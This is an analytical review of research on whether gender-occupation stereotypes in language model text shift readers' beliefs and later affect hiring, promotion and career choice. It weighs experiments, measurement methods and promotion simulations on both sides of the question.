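# How Gender Stereotypes in Language Model Text May Affect People's Beliefs and, Later, Who Gets Which Work

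## How a stereotype in a text could affect who gets a job

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from statistical patterns in enormous collections of human text, and those patterns include stereotypes. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model that accurately reproduces the patterns in its training text will reproduce the unfair ones too. One such pattern is the gender-occupation stereotype, a general belief that an occupation belongs to, or suits, one gender. Some researchers fear that people who read these models' text, or write with their help, absorb such beliefs and later act on them when they hire, promote or advise others, or choose their own careers. Other researchers doubt that exposure changes people much.

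Suppose a student asks a chatbot what career would suit a female friend who has helped flood victims with a university club, built a working circuit prototype, counselled new students and run a small photography business. The chatbot suggests social work, and the student passes the suggestion on. Eight years later the student, now an engineer, sits on a hiring panel that doesn't use AI and finds the female candidate slightly less convincing than the male one. The worry is that the chatbot contributed to that judgment.

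The friend's profile comes from a real experiment. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) wrote four such biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. They had 123 undergraduates write career plans for the people described, some with a chatbot's help. The hiring panel is invented, as the experiment ended with the plans and a short survey. But asking AI for career advice is common. In BDO's *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people aged 18 to 25, 29% used AI tools to inform career decisions. CDI's *A fifth of graduates use AI tools for 'careers advice'* describes a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 students and graduates. Nearly a fifth had used such tools for careers advice, and 84% of those users rated them helpful or very helpful.

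### Two kinds of harm

Most of this literature relies on the distinction between representational and allocational harm that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in "The Problem with Bias", a paper for the 2017 SIGCIS conference, a meeting of scholars who study computing and society. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for instance when it is stereotyped or left out. Allocational (or "allocative") harm arises when a person or system distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs, pay or places, unfairly between groups.

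Crawford presented the distinction to a larger audience later that year, in a keynote at a machine learning conference, as Gizmodo (2017) reported. A bank's program causes allocational harm if it keeps refusing mortgages to women. Google Photos caused representational harm when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Crawford held that representational harm occurs whether or not anyone loses a resource. The web page *Bias I* reproduces a comparison from the keynote, which describes allocational harm as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise.

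Researchers often call the first kind "upstream" of the second, meaning that the portrayal comes first and later affects who gets or loses a job. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) uses the word, citing Crawford. Crawford's example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who noticed that Google searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that an employer who looked up an applicant and saw such an advertisement might turn the applicant down. The example concerns race and advertising rather than gender and language models.

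"Upstream" covers more than one route, though, and some don't involve any change in a reader's beliefs. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes a route through software, in which representational harms lead a system to perform worse for some groups, and those groups then miss out on a resource or an opportunity. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that 16% named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocational one. When the immediate harm was stereotyping, the distant one was usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering, where the stereotype passes from one program into another. The student on the hiring panel illustrates a different route, through a person's beliefs. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest to it in *Taxonomizing and Measuring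 Representational Harms*, a paper on software that tags images. They describe outputs that can affect people's understandings, beliefs and attitudes about a group, and so the group's standing in society.

Researchers had done little to measure either route when these reviews appeared. Thirty of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues read gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Rauh and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, and found none that directly measured whether anything was distributed unfairly. Both groups add that representational harm matters even if nobody loses a job. This is relevant to how to define it and whether to count the distress of people who encounter the stereotype (experiential harm) as well as changes in beliefs and conduct (pragmatic harm).

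### The five links

For the chatbot's suggestion to reach the hiring panel, five things have to happen.

1. A model writes stereotyped text. A single suggestion of social work proves little, because the friend did counsel new students. The stereotype shows only if the same biography under a man's name tends to bring up engineering. Rauh and colleagues make the same point with the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless once and a problem if a model's doctors are nearly always men.
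2. A person takes the text up. The student reads the suggestion, accepts it, and perhaps copies its wording into a message to the friend.
3. The person's beliefs change. With the chatbot closed, the student now links women with caring work a little more strongly than before.
4. The change persists. It is still there after weeks, months or, in this case, eight years of other experience, much of which may push the other way.
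5. A later decision distributes something unequally. The student scores a woman lower than an equally good man, and the score affects who gets the post.

The effect of a chain like this gets weaker as the chain gets longer. If, for illustration, each of the last four links passed on half of the slant it received, one sixteenth of the original slant would reach the hiring panel. If any link passed on none of it, the slant would not reach the panel at all. People disagree about whether many such small effects add up across millions of readers.

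Most experiments test one or two of the links, but it is easy to read more into their results. Hossain and colleagues tested the first two. They instructed one version of a model to suggest stereotypical jobs, and 93.5% of the career plans it wrote for women named an occupation in which women hold more than 60% of US jobs. Students who wrote with that version then produced more stereotyped essays than students who wrote with a neutral version or alone. This is bias transfer, in which a model's bias appears in text or decisions that a person produces while using it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that students may "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" in this way. Their evidence is that the students noticed nothing unusual and reported no more influence than the neutral group did, which is evidence about awareness. The experiment did not measure internalising, which would be belief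 change, a shift in a person's own associations or estimates that remains when the model's output is gone.

### Immediate and delayed harm

A language model can also cause allocational harm faster. Weidinger and colleagues warn that tools that analyse CVs could recommend members of some groups less often, and that career-advice tools could steer them towards lower-paid work. They cite Amazon's attempt to train a model that ranked applicants by their CVs. The company's past hiring had favoured men, and the model learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for the word, but the bias against women continued, and the company dropped the project.

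A language model's output can cause immediate harm when someone uses it to decide who gets a job. It can also cause delayed harm by changing a person's beliefs, which can lead that person to decide unfairly later without using the model. Both kinds of harm can occur in the same workplace.

| Setting | Immediate allocational harm | Delayed allocational harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A recruiter invites the candidates at the top of a model's ranking, which places women lower for engineering posts. | A recruiter who has read many model-written texts about male engineers ranks the CVs unaided and places women lower. |
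| Promotion | A manager files a model's appraisal that praises a woman's warmth and omits her results, and the committee promotes a colleague. | A manager who used the model for years writes the next appraisal alone, with the same omissions. |
| Career choice | A student leaves engineering off her applications because the chatbot left it off its list that evening. | A student comes to feel that engineering does not suit women, and two years later does not apply. |

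Delayed harm requires all five links, but immediate harm can occur without belief change or persistence, because a recruiter in a hurry can follow a ranking without thinking any worse of female engineers. Evidence that people follow biased recommendations therefore supports the claim of immediate harm but doesn't show whether delayed harm occurs. An employer can end the immediate harm by switching off the tool, but the recruiter would keep any belief that had already changed.

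The older definitions of allocational harm fit the immediate kind better than the delayed kind. Blodgett and colleagues describe it as an automated system handing out credit or jobs unfairly, but in the delayed kind a person hands them out. Rauh and colleagues define the harm by the unfair distribution, whoever is responsible for it, so their definition covers both kinds.

### Descriptive and prescriptive beliefs

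"Most nurses are women" is a descriptive belief, which anyone can check against employment statistics. "Nursing suits women" is a prescriptive belief about who belongs in the job, so those statistics can't settle it. People often hold both beliefs, but a text can change one without changing the other. For example, someone who reads about fifty fictional nurses, all of them women, may raise their estimate of the share of women in nursing and still think men are just as suited to the work.

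The experiment by Hossain and colleagues used a prescriptive stereotype in its biased prompt and a descriptive one in its scoring. The prompt told the model to treat women as naturally warm and "suited to collaborative roles", and men as naturally driven and suited to leadership. An essay was scored as stereotype-congruent, meaning that it matched the stereotype, if it recommended a woman for an occupation in which women hold more than 60% of US jobs, or a man for one in which men do. Women hold 79% of primary school teaching jobs, so a student who recommended teaching because the woman in the biography had tutored first-year students would score the same as one who thought women belonged in classrooms.

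Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024) note in *The Ethics of AI in Education* that a language model can accurately reflect how a society uses gendered language and still reinforce its stereotypes. Prescriptive beliefs seem to be the more direct threat in hiring, since the descriptive belief that most engineers are men gives a panel no reason to doubt a woman it interviews. But descriptive beliefs can still affect who enters a field, for example when a student avoids one because she expects to be the only woman in it.

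### How researchers measure the links

The first two links concern text, and a common measure of text is an agentic-language score. The score is the share of sentences that stress drive and achievement (agentic) rather than warmth and cooperation (communal), so an essay with 12 agentic sentences out of 20 scores 0.6. Hossain and colleagues classified every sentence of every essay with a program that was about 92% accurate on test sentences. Among students who used the biased chatbot, essays about men averaged 0.723 and essays about women 0.481, a gap of 0.242. The score measures only wording, so it cannot show what the writer thinks of women, and communal sentences are often praise.

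Finding out whether a text changed a reader's beliefs requires testing the reader. One such test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. Words appear one at a time, and the person sorts them as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, male names share a key with engineering words, and female names share the other key with nursing words. In another round, the pairings are switched. Researchers interpret faster sorting in the first round than in the second as a sign of a stronger mental association between men and engineering.

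A person can have a faster time without agreeing with the stereotype, since years among mostly male engineers could produce the same result. A faster time also doesn't show how the person will behave, because pressing a key within a second is very different from judging a CV, and psychologists still dispute how well IAT scores predict behaviour. A change in IAT scores is therefore evidence for the third link, or for the fourth if the researchers repeat the test weeks later, but it does not test the fifth.

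Scales of explicit belief ask people directly what they think. A researcher may measure a descriptive belief by asking how many of 100 engineers are women, or a prescriptive one by asking how much the person agrees, from 1 to 7, that engineering suits men better. People can see what these questions are about, so they may give a socially acceptable answer instead of what they believe.

These measures use different units, so researchers convert differences to a common scale. One such scale, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. In the biased-chatbot essays, the spread was about 0.16, so the gap of 0.242 gives a d of about 1.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

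Odds ratios compare groups on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an essay recommended a stereotypical job. With the biased chatbot, 30 essays did and 12 did not, so the odds were 30 to 12, or 2.5. With the neutral chatbot, 16 did and 25 did not, so the odds were 0.64. Dividing 2.5 by 0.64 gives an odds ratio of 3.9. The rates were 71% and 39%, so a stereotypical recommendation was about 1.8 times as likely with the biased chatbot, although Hossain and colleagues at one point misdescribe the odds ratio as "four times as likely".

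A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the gap in agentic language with the biased chatbot, the interval ran from 0.150 to 0.330, entirely above zero. With the neutral chatbot, the gap was 0.032, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.122. That range includes zero, so there may have been no gap. It also includes 0.117, the gap among students who wrote without AI. With only about 20 essays in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the neutral chatbot had reduced the students' own stereotyping or left it unchanged.

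## The view that biased text leads to unequal outcomes over time

Researchers who hold this view usually state it in a sentence or two, in papers on other topics. Together, their statements form an argument with five premises.

1. Language models keep linking certain jobs to one gender, in text that very many people read.
2. People who keep meeting the link come to expect it in real life.
3. The expectation outlasts the reading.
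4. People who hold the expectation judge men and women differently for the same job, or rule out jobs for themselves.
5. Each judgment makes a small difference, but a career contains many judgments, and the differences add up.

If all five are true, women get fewer engineering jobs, and men fewer nursing jobs, than they would without language models. People held these stereotypes long before chatbots existed, so the view requires that the models make them stronger than they would otherwise be.

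### From repeated associations to expectations

Kirk, Jun and colleagues give the best-known wording of the second premise in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021). They warn that a model which often links a group to a few occupations may lead to "conditioned expectations in job hiring", where someone seems well suited to a job because of their demographic group. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, complete 396,000 sentences such as "The woman works as a ...". Eight occupations made up half of the jobs in its sentences about women, compared with sixteen for men. A quarter of the women were waitresses or nurses.

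No recruiters read these sentences. To link text to hiring, Kirk and colleagues cite a field experiment on gender stereotypes in hiring. Such an experiment can show that employers treat men and women differently, but not where employers got their expectations. It is also unclear whether the expectations in the warning are a recruiter's or are built into software that scans CVs, which the paper mentions as a use for such models. Only the first case would involve a change in someone's beliefs.

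The paper's comparison with US employment data complicates the first premise, because GPT-2's sentences were less stereotyped than the real workforce on one measure and more stereotyped on another. In occupations where women hold less than a quarter of the jobs, GPT-2 overstated their share by 8.7 percentage points on average, and where they hold more than three quarters, it understated their share by 6.5 points. Someone who treated the sentences as a sample of the workforce might therefore think that male-dominated jobs are slightly less male than they are. The same reader would also get a very narrow idea of what women do, since the five most common jobs made up 41% of women's jobs in the sentences and 17% in the US data.

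Social role theory, which Alice Eagly and Valerie Steffen set out in 1984, offers one explanation of why readers form expectations from text. On this theory, people form beliefs about what men and women are like by observing, over years, which roles they occupy. These beliefs then become beliefs about what men and women should be like. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) start from this theory in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* and hold that when such biases enter machine learning models, they "serve to reinforce and propagate stereotypes further".

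The theory is about roles that people see others occupy, and readers may not treat a fictional nurse as someone they have observed. The closest support that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi offer is research on children, who form rigid ideas about occupations partly from the gendered words adults use for those jobs. Their own experiment used three programs that rate how positive a text is to compare 800 sentences about men and women, and did not involve readers.

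### Why people might believe a chatbot

Some cognitive scientists argue that people adopt beliefs from chatbots unusually easily and find those beliefs hard to give up. They give three reasons, all from older research on how people learn.

People learn more from a source that seems knowledgeable. Mark Sabbagh and Dare Baldwin found in 2001 that young children learned better from a speaker who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. In conversation, adults show doubt by pausing, correcting themselves or adding "I think". A chatbot's list of suitable careers is often written in fluent prose with few such signs, and users readily attribute intelligence and intentions to the program.

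People ask a chatbot a question when they are unsure of the answer, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight. This is the main support for the third premise, that expectations last. The student who asked what career would suit a friend had no firm view beforehand and little reason to reconsider the question later.

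The remaining reason is repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2022 that the more often people encountered a false statement, the more strongly they believed it, even when it contradicted something they already knew.

These findings apply imperfectly to gender and jobs. Fazio's participants judged explicit statements, but a chatbot seldom states that women belong in social work, so a user would have to pick up the stereotype from a pattern across many answers. The point about timing is also weaker for routine tasks. A manager who asks for help with a reference letter is unsure how to phrase it, and probably isn't wondering whether women make good engineers.

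An example from the courts comes closer, although it concerns race. The sociologist Angèle Christin suggested in 2018 that judges who see a program's predictions of reoffending may adjust their sentences to match. If the program rates Black defendants as higher risk than white defendants with identical records, a judge might come to believe that Black defendants reoffend more often, and might go on believing it after the court stops using the program, which would be delayed allocational harm. But the lasting belief is a prediction that nobody has tested by measuring judges' beliefs after a court withdrew such a program.

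### How models differ from older media

Stereotypes about gender and work are common in older media. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, cite research showing that children's books under-represent female characters and that men have more speaking time than women in commercial films. Anyone who thinks language models will make this problem worse has to explain what the models add to it.

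One argument for this view is scale. A careers adviser who steers women towards teaching affects a few hundred people, and a colleague may lean the other way. A popular chatbot gives advice with the same slant to millions of people, so the errors don't cancel out. Unlike a two-hour film, it also reaches the same person repeatedly, in emails, job advertisements, appraisals and homework.

Biased text from a language model may also influence readers because it seems neutral. Readers can discount a columnist whose opinions they know, but they have no reason to correct for a slant they don't suspect. Baumler and Daumé observe that users and developers may regard a phone keyboard's word suggestions as neutral, although the underlying models often pick up social biases and even amplify them.

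Finally, new models learn from text that earlier models wrote, because people publish that text and developers collect it from the web. A stereotype could grow stronger with each round, and Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot have tested a related loop between people and AI systems in the laboratory. How far this happens with gender and jobs depends on how developers select their training data and adjust their models afterwards. The scale of chatbot use could also help reduce stereotypes, because a company can change a chatbot's advice for all its users in a day, which is impossible with novels already in print.

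### From stereotype to decision

For the fourth premise, Baumler and Daumé use what they call a standard model in social psychology, taken from Susan Fiske's work. In this model, stereotypes, which are over-generalised views about a group, contribute to prejudice, which in turn contributes to discrimination, meaning action against the group. Baumler and Daumé describe prejudice as the beliefs a person holds about the group, though many psychologists would speak of feelings. Their experiment was about the stories people write with stereotyped suggestions, but they use the model to explain why those suggestions might matter beyond the stories, and see "further potential for model biases to affect users' views in the longer term".

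The middle stage fits gender and jobs rather badly. A manager can like and respect women and still pass one over for site engineer because he pictures a man in the job. The stereotype may therefore affect his decision directly, without any hostility. Stereotypes can also affect career choices without any employer discriminating. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which people don't apply for a job because they think they don't fit the stereotype of someone who succeeds in it. The shortage of applicants then makes the stereotype look accurate.

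Some evidence suggests that hiring decisions can change while stereotypes stay the same. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi cite a study that found gender stereotypes about occupations were stable between 1983 and 2014. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) combines 85 field audits, experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications from men and women and count the replies. The audits cover 44 years and 361,645 applications. From 2009 onwards, the bias against women had disappeared or slightly reversed in male-typed jobs and in jobs with a mixed workforce. If stereotypes reliably led to discrimination, employers should have kept favouring men for male-typed jobs. The bias against men in female-typed jobs remained stable.

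That result doesn't refute the fourth premise. The premise predicts the bias against men applying for female-typed jobs, and audits measure only the first reply to an application, not promotion, pay or the decision not to apply. But the result does mean that showing employers believe a stereotype isn't enough to show that their decisions are unfair, because they may hold the belief and correct for it.

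### How small disadvantages add up

Even people who hold this view rarely expect a chatbot to have a large effect on any one decision. They argue that small effects add up, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose 32,000 women and 32,000 men enter a profession with five promotion steps. Half of the men at each level move up to the next, so 1,000 reach the top. If women's chance at each step is 95% of men's, 47.5% of them move up each time and 774 reach the top, where they hold about 44% of the posts. If women face this disadvantage at only one step, 950 reach the top and hold about 49% of the posts. Women's chance of getting through n steps is 0.95ⁿ times men's when the disadvantage applies at every step.

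Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published the most cited version of this argument in 1996. They simulated a company with eight levels that promoted its best-rated staff, and added a small bonus to men's ratings. When gender explained 1% of the variation in ratings (a Cohen's d of about 0.2), women ended up with 35% of the top posts. This small gap has a large effect because promotions go to people at the top of the range, where a small difference in averages matters most. If ratings follow a bell curve and the best tenth of staff move up, a d of 0.2 gives women about 70% of men's chance of promotion in a single round.

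Martell, Emrich and Robison-Cox add in *From bias to exclusion* that segregation can emerge without anyone intending it, when many people each favour men slightly. The process is difficult to see from inside the company, which would explain why managers fail to correct it.

Bias accumulates only if it recurs, points in the same direction each time, and is not corrected along the way. In the invented example, if women's chance were 95% of men's at three steps and 105% at the other two, women would hold 48.6% of the top posts. If the company instead removed the bias after the second step, they would hold 47.4%. The field audits cast some doubt on whether the direction of bias stays the same, since it varied by type of job and over time.

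Correction can also happen without anyone noticing the bias. A woman who has passed several slightly unfair steps is likely to be better than the men at her level, and if her next manager responds to her performance, she recovers some of what she lost. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation and found that its result appeared only after decades of ordinary promotion cycles, and only if the gap in average ratings stayed constant, ratings were equally spread among men and women, and staff left at random at a low, steady rate. When leaving depended more on performance, the effect of the bias shrank. Differences in the spread of ratings often had larger cumulative effects than differences in the average.

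A larger simulation suggests that biased ratings alone can't explain how few women reach the top. In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) modelled companies with up to 27,531 managers. Even when bias explained 5% of the variation in ratings, women's share of the upper levels stayed above their 17% target. It fell much further when they added a division between line and staff jobs. With both the bias and this division, women held 5% of chief executive posts in the large company and 10% in the small one.

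These figures describe the total bias in a workplace, and a language model could be responsible for only part of it. Suppose women's chance at each step would be 95% of men's without the model, and years of reading its stereotyped text lower that to 94.5%. In the invented profession, 754 women would then reach the top instead of 774, and their share would fall from 43.6% to 43.0%. Twenty fewer women reaching the top is a real harm, and the number would be far larger across a whole economy. But supporters of the view have to defend this drop of 0.6 percentage points rather than the whole gap between 44% and 50%.

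### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists had a similar argument about implicit bias and race. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined studies of how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts discrimination, and found an average correlation of 0.148 for tests about Black and white people. An earlier review by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had found 0.236. Both are low, since 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlations shows that the test explains 2.2% of the variation in behaviour by Oswald's estimate and 5.6% by Greenwald's.

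Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, replied that even the lower figure could matter to society if the bias affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly. To illustrate the first case, they used figures on police stops in New York. They calculated that the gap between stops of Black and white people would shrink by 9,976 stops a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the test instead of one above it. To illustrate repeated effects, they imagined a majority group with a 99% chance of avoiding a bad outcome each time and a minority group with a 98% chance. After 25 occasions, 78% of the majority would have avoided every bad outcome, compared with 60% of the minority.

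They also pointed to the four-fifths rule in American law, under which courts can treat it as a sign of discrimination if one group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as another. An employer who gave women 95% of men's chance of promotion at each step would satisfy the rule every time, but women's chance of being promoted at all five of five steps would be only 77% of men's.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, objected that these thought experiments rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". For example, laboratory correlations may not hold in actual policing, and a correlation does not show that lowering officers' scores would change their behavior. The calculation with 25 occasions also counts anyone with a single bad outcome as having lost for good, though someone who misses a promotion this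 year may get it next year.

In the 2013 review, tests of attitudes, meaning how much people like a group, had an average correlation of 0.16 with discrimination. For tests of stereotypes, the average was 0.03, plus or minus 0.11. A test of whether people associate men with engineering measures a stereotype. The studies concerned race and ethnicity, and the margin leaves room for a modest effect, but the results give little reason to expect that a shift in scores on such a test would change who gets hired.

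Both sides could be right. Small effects can accumulate, as the arithmetic shows, but nobody had shown that these ones do. Primbs and colleagues (2022), writing about small effects in psychology generally, reasonably argue that anyone who calls a small effect consequential should offer evidence or at least "a falsifiable line of reasoning". For language models, this means stating the size and direction of the effect on each decision and the number of decisions affected.

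### Stereotypes that pass through software

Stereotyped data can also lead to unfair allocation without changing anyone's mind, and here researchers can write the mechanism down exactly. In *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), a stereotype is a distortion of the data about a group. The data describe each person as a point p, and the stereotype pulls every member of the group towards one typical member, the exemplar c:

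p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

The number α measures the strength of the stereotype. At 0 the data are unchanged, and at 1 every member of the group looks identical to the exemplar. Suppose the data score engineering skill from 0 to 100, the exemplar for women scores 40, and α is 0.5. A woman who should score 90 then scores 65. A man who should score 70 still scores 70, because the distortion applies only to women. A program that ranks by score will therefore choose him over her.

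Abbasi and colleagues also use a model in which stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups. It multiplies the true share of a group that has some trait by the ratio between the two groups' shares, raised to the power ρ, and then rescales so that the shares add up to one. If 20% of women and 10% of men did caring work, the ratio would be 2, and with ρ set at 2, people would believe that 56% of women did caring work.

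They then work out the consequences for common machine learning methods. In linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, the weights change partly in proportion to α and partly in proportion to its square, so the harm can grow faster than the stereotype. They also show that if the two groups are really alike, an engineer can reverse the distortion by comparing the groups to estimate α and c, then moving the points back. This worked on artificial data.

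The value of α is unknown when bias passes through people. A recruiter who reads stereotyped text may absorb half of the slant or none of it, may soon forget it, or may notice it and shift toward the opposite view. Nobody can estimate how much the text has distorted a recruiter's judgment and then subtract that distortion. Delayed harm is therefore harder to repair if it occurs, and much harder to establish.

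### What experiments can test

Experiments can test the first four premises separately, provided that each one includes a suitable comparison.

| Premise | What an experiment has to do | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep linking jobs to one gender | Give a model the same task many times under men's and women's names, and compare the results with what people write | The model's text is no more stereotyped than what people would otherwise read |
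| Readers come to expect the link | Assign people at random to stereotyped or neutral text, take it away, and measure their associations or estimates | Both groups answer alike, in a study large enough to detect a small difference |
| The expectation lasts | Test the same people again after weeks or months | The difference between the groups has gone |
| The expectation affects decisions | Have the same people, without the model, choose between equally qualified men and women, or choose a career | They decide alike although their beliefs differ |

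Researchers cannot randomly assign people to thirty years of chatbot use, so they need another way to study how the effects of biased text accumulate. They can measure whether a tenth exposure adds anything to the first nine, and whether the resulting decisions are biased in the same direction across different jobs. Simulations of promotion could then use those measurements instead of the assumed values they use now.

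## The view that exposure changes little and that the harm lies elsewhere

A sceptic can accept that language models write stereotyped text and still doubt that it affects who gets a job. People learn to associate jobs with genders long before they use a chatbot, and the people around them keep reinforcing this, so a few more examples should make little difference. On this view, the text may still do harm by distressing or demeaning the people it portrays, and critics can object to that without proving that anyone lost a job.

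### Stereotypes that readers already hold

Suppose a reader remembers 1,000 examples of engineers, 850 of them men. Reading about fifty more male engineers in a chatbot's answers would raise the share of men only from 85% to 85.7%, so the reader's beliefs would barely change. The effect would be much larger for an unfamiliar job. If someone had come across ten gem cutters, five of them men, reading about fifty more male ones would raise the share from 50% to 92%. This arithmetic counts every example equally, though advice about a reader's own career probably carries more weight than a passing mention in a novel.

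*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives an idea of how strongly people already associate gender with career and family. In it, 1,247 US adults read ten short exchanges written like social media posts, then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that pairs men's and women's names with career and family words. The control group, which read only about neutral topics such as hiking and pets, had an average score of 0.55 among women and 0.42 among men. A score of 0 means no association, and researchers commonly call scores between 0.35 and 0.65 moderate. For another group, five of the ten exchanges contained a blunt stereotype, such as that women are bad at science, followed by a noncommittal reply. That group's average score did not differ significantly from the control group's.

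Two more groups read the same stereotypes followed by rebuttals that ChatGPT had written, and their averages did not differ significantly either. Saturation could explain why the stereotypes did not strengthen the association, but not why the rebuttals did not weaken it. Five short posts may be too little exposure to change such an association in either direction. The one clear exception was among participants over 35, who scored lower after reading rebuttals that cited facts.

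Saturation is a poor explanation for why reading posts with gender stereotypes didn't increase people's stated agreement with them. Participants' average agreement with five common stereotypes was 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left plenty of room for an increase. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest that obvious stereotypes may strike people as unfair and lead them to suppress their own bias. Readers can't react this way to a slant in a chatbot's advice if they don't notice it. The posts were also about traits such as assertiveness, not jobs.

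People's writing also has room to become more stereotypical. Among the students that Hossain and colleagues studied, 45% of those who wrote without AI recommended a stereotypical occupation, and the biased chatbot raised that figure to 71%.

Another difficulty with the argument is that a stereotype may be strong because people keep encountering it, and might fade if they stopped. Stereotyped text could then sustain the stereotype without strengthening it, and an experiment that adds one more exposure would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to reduce some people's exposure for months and see whether the stereotype weakened.

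### One source among many

People also learn about jobs from colleagues, relatives, films and their own workplaces. Suppose someone comes across 190 portrayals of engineers from these other sources in a month, and 85% of them are of men. If a chatbot adds ten more, all of men, the overall share rises only to 85.75%.

The effect of exposure also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A student who asks it for advice instead of an uncle who thinks engineering is for boys may encounter fewer stereotypes. Kirk and colleagues found that even GPT-2 overstated women's share of male-dominated jobs.

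This argument gets weaker as people rely more on chatbots. If half of the 200 portrayals came from a chatbot, the same slant would add 7.5 points. The other sources are also becoming less independent, because a colleague may have used a model to write an email or a job advertisement.

### A direct test with search results

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, tested how stereotyped output affects the people who see it. They distinguish pragmatic harm, a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group, from experiential harm, the distress that people report when they encounter the stereotype. Delayed allocational harm requires pragmatic harm. Experiential harm can occur without any change in beliefs, because a woman can find a text demeaning even if it never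 influences a recruiter.

The experiments concerned software that finds objects in photographs. In Study 1, 80 people said which of 80 objects Americans associate with men or with women. More than half saw a stereotype in 13 objects, such as handbags and ties. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards. But earlier researchers had treated it as a stereotype when a program tended to find keyboards in pictures of men.

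Study 2 analysed the reasons these participants gave. When they explained why an object was a stereotype, 45% of their answers were descriptive, for instance that women often carry handbags, and only 3% were prescriptive. But when they explained why a stereotype was harmful, 66% of their answers were that it restricts or excludes people. People may therefore recognise a stereotype by what is common but object to it because of what it seems to require of people.

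Study 3a tested for pragmatic harm. Each of 600 people saw a page of search results and imagined it came from their own phone. The page showed eight pictures, three of which the software had wrongly included. In the stereotype-reinforcing version, the search was for "oven" and the three errors were pictures of women. In the stereotype-violating version, the errors were pictures of men. The neutral version had the same pictures as the reinforcing one, but the search was for "bowl". The same pictures could be used for both searches because the five correct ones all contained both an oven and a bowl. Other participants saw pages about hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

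Participants described the page, then wrote tags and captions for new pictures. After seeing the page again, they estimated who uses the objects and who tends to be the homemaker, and rated women's warmth and competence. They also reported feelings towards women, such as admiration and pity, and answered questions about benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are delicate and need men's protection. With eleven measures in all, chance alone would produce at least one apparently significant difference about 43% of the time if the measures were independent, so Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the differences they had predicted remained significant.

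The study used pictures to test the third link, belief change. It had no later session, so it did not test persistence. The only behaviour it measured was labelling pictures, so it did not test unequal decisions about jobs.

### What the null result rules out

Each version of the page had about 200 viewers, so the standard error of Cohen's d between two versions is roughly √(2/200), or 0.1. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or a d of 0.28. A simple correction for testing ten measures would raise that to about 0.36. Even without a correction, the study would have missed a true effect of 0.1 about five times in six.

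Effects as large as 0.28 would have been surprising. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Procedures that directly strengthened an association shifted implicit measures, such as IAT scores, by an average of 0.21, in units close to Cohen's d. Those that did so indirectly shifted them by 0.14. Effects on people's stated views, which Study 3a mostly relied on, tended to be smaller. Three mislabelled photographs would therefore have had to produce larger effects than procedures that psychologists had designed to change people's associations.

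The photographs also differed from a chatbot's advice because each had a label reading "In image" or "Not in image", so participants could see that the software was mistaken when it connected women with ovens. When a chatbot suggests social work to a woman who builds circuits, nothing marks the suggestion as a mistake. However, participants saw the page again just before the questions about beliefs, so even a short-lived effect had a good chance of appearing.

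Wang and colleagues suspect that pragmatic harms are too "diffuse and long-term" for an experiment like theirs, and think long-term observational studies would be better for studying them. They may be right, but their suspicion isn't evidence of harm, because the results would look the same if there were no effect.

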